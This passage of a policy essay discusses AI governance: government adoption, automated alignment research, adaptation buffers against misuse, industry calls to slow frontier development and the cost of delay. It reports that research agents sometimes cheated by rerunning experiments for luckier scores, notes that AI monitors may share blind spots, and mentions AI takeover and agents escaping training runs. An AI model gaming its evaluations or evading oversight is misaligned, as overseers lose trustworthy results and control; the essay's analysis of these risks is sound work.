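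The obstacles are mostly procedural. In 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse noted that civil servants in sensitive areas could not easily use the most powerful models available to the public. Outsiders could prepare tools for officials to use in an emergency. A commenter on *The AI Adoption Gap* doubted that this would save much time, because officials would still need several levels of approval, a procurement process and training. If approval took eighteen months and AI's time horizon kept doubling every four and a half months, the horizon would grow 16-fold before anyone in the agency could use the approved model. Approving a supplier once for all its later models would avoid much of this delay, but would mean trusting models that nobody in government had tested.

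Officials may also ignore good advice. Governments can already consult impartial experts, but MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that politicians often choose advisers for their loyalty or ideology. They could choose AI advisers in the same way.

Using AI everywhere also has risks. Another reader of *The AI Adoption Gap* wanted more discussion of the downsides, starting with governments' dependence on AI. An agency that can't work without AI would struggle to shut down a faulty system, so the government that adopts AI fastest might also find it hardest to reverse course. It is safer to start by using AI for monitoring than for decisions, because an official can check an alert before acting on it.

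### Problems that can wait for better AI

Some people who expect superintelligence think preparing for most other problems is a waste of effort. They reason that if the superintelligence has the wrong goals, it will take over and nothing else will matter, and if it has the right goals, it can solve the other problems better than people could.

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that some problems can be left to later AI. If AI will soon find new drugs quickly, chemists who search by hand today will make little difference to the drugs available later. They also see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology or for technology that reshapes people's preferences, since both will probably arrive late, when better AI can help.

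Other problems may arrive before the AI that could solve them. A small group could use moderately capable AI to seize control of a country. The group would then also control any better system that arrived later, so nobody else could use it to restore the old balance of power. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to come earlier than a takeover by AI itself, because it would be easier for AI to seize power with the help of people who already had some.

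Some solutions are available only for a limited time. Governments are now setting rules for autonomous weapons that may affect how many drones armies build later. Treaties take years to negotiate, and officials have to learn the subject before they can judge advice on it. The people in office when very capable AI arrives will have won their positions months or years earlier.

Uncertainty about who will win also makes fair agreements easier. Suppose a country has a 20% chance of gaining all the power and resources that superintelligence brings. A guaranteed 20% share has the same average value, and most governments should prefer it because it rules out ending up with nothing. After the race, the winner would have no such reason to share. Both sides therefore have to agree before they know who has won, and make the agreement binding enough that the winner can't abandon it. MacAskill and Moorhouse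 admit that making such promises credible is very hard.

The argument for waiting is strongest for problems that come late and that people could still fix afterwards. It is weakest for concentration of power, because the people who would have to ask AI for help might no longer be able to.

### AI that does safety research

MacAskill and Moorhouse also think that work done now could let AI start helping sooner. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner, a team in Anthropic's fellowship programme, tested part of this idea in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They asked whether AI agents could find ways to correct bad behaviour in other models, and chose ten kinds of behaviour, including deception, flattery and help with harmful requests.

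For each one, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method and used it to train a small model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program scored the result on three to five tests, and the agents shared their results before trying again. The score for each test was the share of the gap to perfection that the training closed:

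(new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that rose from 60% to 80% would have closed half of its gap to 100%. The program combined the test results with a geometric mean, which penalises uneven progress, so an agent couldn't do well by fixing one test and neglecting another. If a method closed 90%, 90% and 10% of the gap on three tests, its ordinary average would be 63% but its geometric mean only 43%.

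The agents improved the models on all ten problems. Their best methods also worked on unseen tests and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues paid 28 experienced safety researchers to propose methods, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven problems the researchers had addressed, taking 6.4 hours on average. At $4 an hour for each agent, a full run cost at most about $960 in model use, less than the cost of eight hours of one researcher's work at the study's rate of $150 an hour.

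This is impressive, but the comparison with humans is uneven. The researchers could not test and revise their ideas before submitting them, while the agents tried roughly 150 methods for each problem, and the highest of that many noisy scores is partly due to luck. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* compares the agents' 85% on deception with 20% for the average human proposal, but the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human one. Chen and colleagues sensibly suggest that agents find promising methods and people refine them.

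Anthropic also reports that the fixes didn't degrade the models' general abilities, but the appendix to the full study shows that scores on a test of following instructions fell for all ten problems, by about 10 to 12 percentage points for five of them. The check for lost ability was too coarse to reject such drops, and each drop alone could be chance. If the results were independent, all ten scores would fall by chance only about once in a thousand times. They aren't fully independent, because some of the problems used the same starting model, but the pattern still suggests that the safer models became worse at doing what people asked.

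Chen and colleagues then gave Claude Sonnet 5 the harder task of improving an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its safety training. After 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. If that result holds for future models, developers could use a model they have already tested to help train a stronger one.

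The main limit is that every problem in the study already had a test. Nobody can train an agent to reduce a failure that people haven't noticed, so this kind of research speeds up implementation but not detection. Some failures may appear only when an agent works for days. If every attempt took two days to evaluate, each agent would get one attempt in its 48 hours instead of about thirty. Chen and colleagues therefore worry that safety may improve more slowly than capability, which is easier to measure.

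The agents also sometimes cheated. Another copy of Opus 4.8 caught them in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly repeating a run in the hope of a luckier score. Claude models did the research, checked it for cheating and judged many of the results, so people would have to find any blind spot the models share.

### Preparing before attackers have the technology

Defenders often have some warning of harms from AI misuse. A dangerous ability usually appears first in a few expensive models, and cheaper models catch up later. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls the time in between an adaptation buffer. In that time, people know what criminals and terrorists will soon be able to do with AI and can strengthen their defences.

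Toner points out that training the most advanced models keeps getting more expensive, so few organisations can do it, while matching any fixed level of ability gets cheaper every year. A model that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end laptop only a couple of years later. Suppose a dangerous model costs $100 million to build at first and a criminal group can afford $100,000. If the cost falls tenfold a year, there is a buffer of three years before the group can afford to build it. If AI progress doubles in speed and the cost falls a hundredfold a year, the buffer lasts eighteen months.

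Toner opposes trying to keep dangerous AI out of the wrong hands forever, because as the necessary computing power shrank, governments would have to watch more and more people and would become less successful at it. She would accept short delays to the wide release of new abilities, and she wants companies to test for dangerous ones earlier so that defenders learn of them sooner. Governments could use the time gained to stockpile protective equipment, check who orders synthetic DNA and help power companies improve their computer security.

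Anthropic created a buffer of this kind with its Mythos model. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the company revealed that the unreleased model could find and exploit flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. Defenders then knew such capabilities were coming while few people could use the model.

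Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues had made a similar case in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024). They define adaptation as reducing the harm expected from a given AI ability without changing how widely it is available. For example, a bank can stop treating a familiar voice on the telephone as proof of identity, so that voice-cloning software does less damage. They recommend adaptation alongside controls on AI itself, which also block beneficial uses and become harder to enforce as more developers become able to build advanced systems.

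In their 2025 essay on AI as normal technology, Narayanan and Kapoor go further and make resilience their main policy. They argue that restricting AI to a few companies would make society more fragile, because a flaw in one widely used model could then affect everything built on it. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a later essay also from the Knight First Amendment Institute, adds that the effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. That effort was partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, while a copied AI model needs no comparable material.

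A hospital that takes four years to replace its computers will not finish within an eighteen-month buffer, so the most useful defences are those that only a few people have to put in place. A browser maker can protect millions of users with one update, and a small number of suppliers can screen most orders for synthetic DNA.

Toner herself doubts that buffers would be enough if AI advanced very fast and several threats arrived within a few years. A new technique could also suddenly make the models that criminals already possess much more capable, leaving no buffer. She also doesn't expect the strategy to work well against loss of control, because people have long experience with others misusing dangerous tools but none with machines more capable than themselves.

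### The calls for a slower pace

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that their companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools to pace automated AI development. The signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta's AI division. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes a version with 1,224 signatures and notes that the signatories were asking for the means to slow down later, not for a slowdown now.

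They also explained why their own employers wouldn't slow down. Each company fears its rivals would overtake it if it slowed down, so all of them keep racing even if all would prefer a slower race.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked for an actual slowdown in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that companies "must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", though progress would still seem fast. He had become convinced partly because AI had started to speed up its own development and partly because of the attack on Hugging Face. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* summarises his three steps:

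1. Each company gives independent evaluators continuing access to check its safety practices.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked development.
3. Democratic governments seek cooperation with authoritarian ones, where they can verify it.

Besides improving safety inside one company, outside evaluators could tell each company whether its rivals have slowed down, which would make it readier to slow down too. Anthropic promised to admit evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same. According to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development*, Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the essay pointed towards the right path, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right".

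Their agreement was looser than it sounded. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk later said research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could hold back new abilities from the public. That would give society more time to adapt before they are released, but it would not address agents that escape from a company's own training runs.

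Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that a commercial race was likely to produce the worst outcomes but objected to letting the industry regulate itself. Anthropic was winning the race at the time and preparing to sell shares to the public, and a slowdown can suit whoever is ahead. This is a reason for governments to set the limits and for outsiders to check them, but it doesn't show that a slower pace would be wrong.

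Governments were less willing than the companies. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to curb China's development and preserve American dominance. Mark Zuckerberg also implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, pointing out that Meta had delayed a model by itself, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). But a company can delay one product for safety and still race to build the next.

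In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned the idea into principles for legislation. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists five: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators with employee-level access, a speed limit to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing the frontier more generally. These were still proposals in early December, and the White House accord set no limit on speed.

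### Does a brake need the whole world?

Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that regulation would prevent explosive growth, because it would have to hold in every major country for a long time. Suppose all countries but one restrict AI and grow by 3% a year, while the exception grows by 30%. If it starts with a tenth of the others' combined output, it will overtake them in about ten years. The others would see this coming and have a strong reason to drop their restrictions.

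There is some evidence that countries can forgo a useful technology, even when others keep it. Most have gone without nuclear weapons for more than half a century despite their military value, although a few built them anyway. Germany, a rich country, closed its last nuclear power stations in 2023 while China was building more. But neither nuclear weapons nor nuclear power offered growth of 30% a year, and the temptation to break an agreement on AI would be much greater.

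A slowdown can be useful even if it is temporary. Preventing explosive growth forever would need lasting global agreement, but people who want time to prepare might need only a few years. A country with a lead can gain some of that time by slowing down on its own. If it is nine months ahead and advances at half its rivals' speed, they take eighteen months to catch up, and by then it has reached the point it would have reached nine months earlier at full speed.

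AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that American regulation would also slow China, because the American models that Chinese companies draw on would be less capable. If so, the American lead would last longer. Training the most advanced models may require hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, so Toner thinks export controls could limit the number of competitors, though they could never stop someone running an old model in a basement. Countries could verify an agreement on the largest training runs more easily than one on all AI.

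Erdil and Besiroglu are therefore probably right that regulation won't block the change permanently, but their argument leaves room for a delay of months or a few years. MacAskill and Moorhouse likewise suggest that the leading country could use its lead to get through the fastest period safely, and could promise to share the benefits so that rivals had less reason to race. They also suggest compulsory safety tests before release, which would slow development somewhat and be worth having anyway. They too think such rules would probably need international agreement to work.

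A stranger idea of theirs is to start the fast period earlier. If researchers improved algorithms quickly now, fewer improvements would remain for AI to make later, and change might be slower at its peak. But the faster start would certainly leave people less time to prepare, and the slower peak is only a prediction.

### What delay would cost

Amodei gives the best-known argument against his own proposal. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. About 60 million people die each year. If AI eventually prevented a tenth of those deaths, and a slower pace delayed this by six months, about three million more people would die.

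That is an enormous loss, but the benefit could be larger. Eight billion people are alive today, so if the same six months reduced the chance of a catastrophe that killed everyone by more than about 0.04 percentage points, the delay would save more lives on average than it lost. It would lose more lives than it saved if it raised that chance, for instance by letting a less careful government take the lead.

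Slowing the pace of new models may also do less harm than the example suggests. People could still use existing models, and drug trials would take years either way. Hospitals and firms could spend the six months learning to use what they already have, which would recover some of the lost benefit.

How much the extra time improves safety depends on how people use it. Amodei wants companies to spend it preventing operational mistakes, testing, and understanding how their models work. OpenAI's second pause, which it used to find and fix security flaws, is encouraging. Governments would need longer. Six months could be enough to hire evaluators and agree on what they should test, but the EU took eight months just to postpone part of its AI law.
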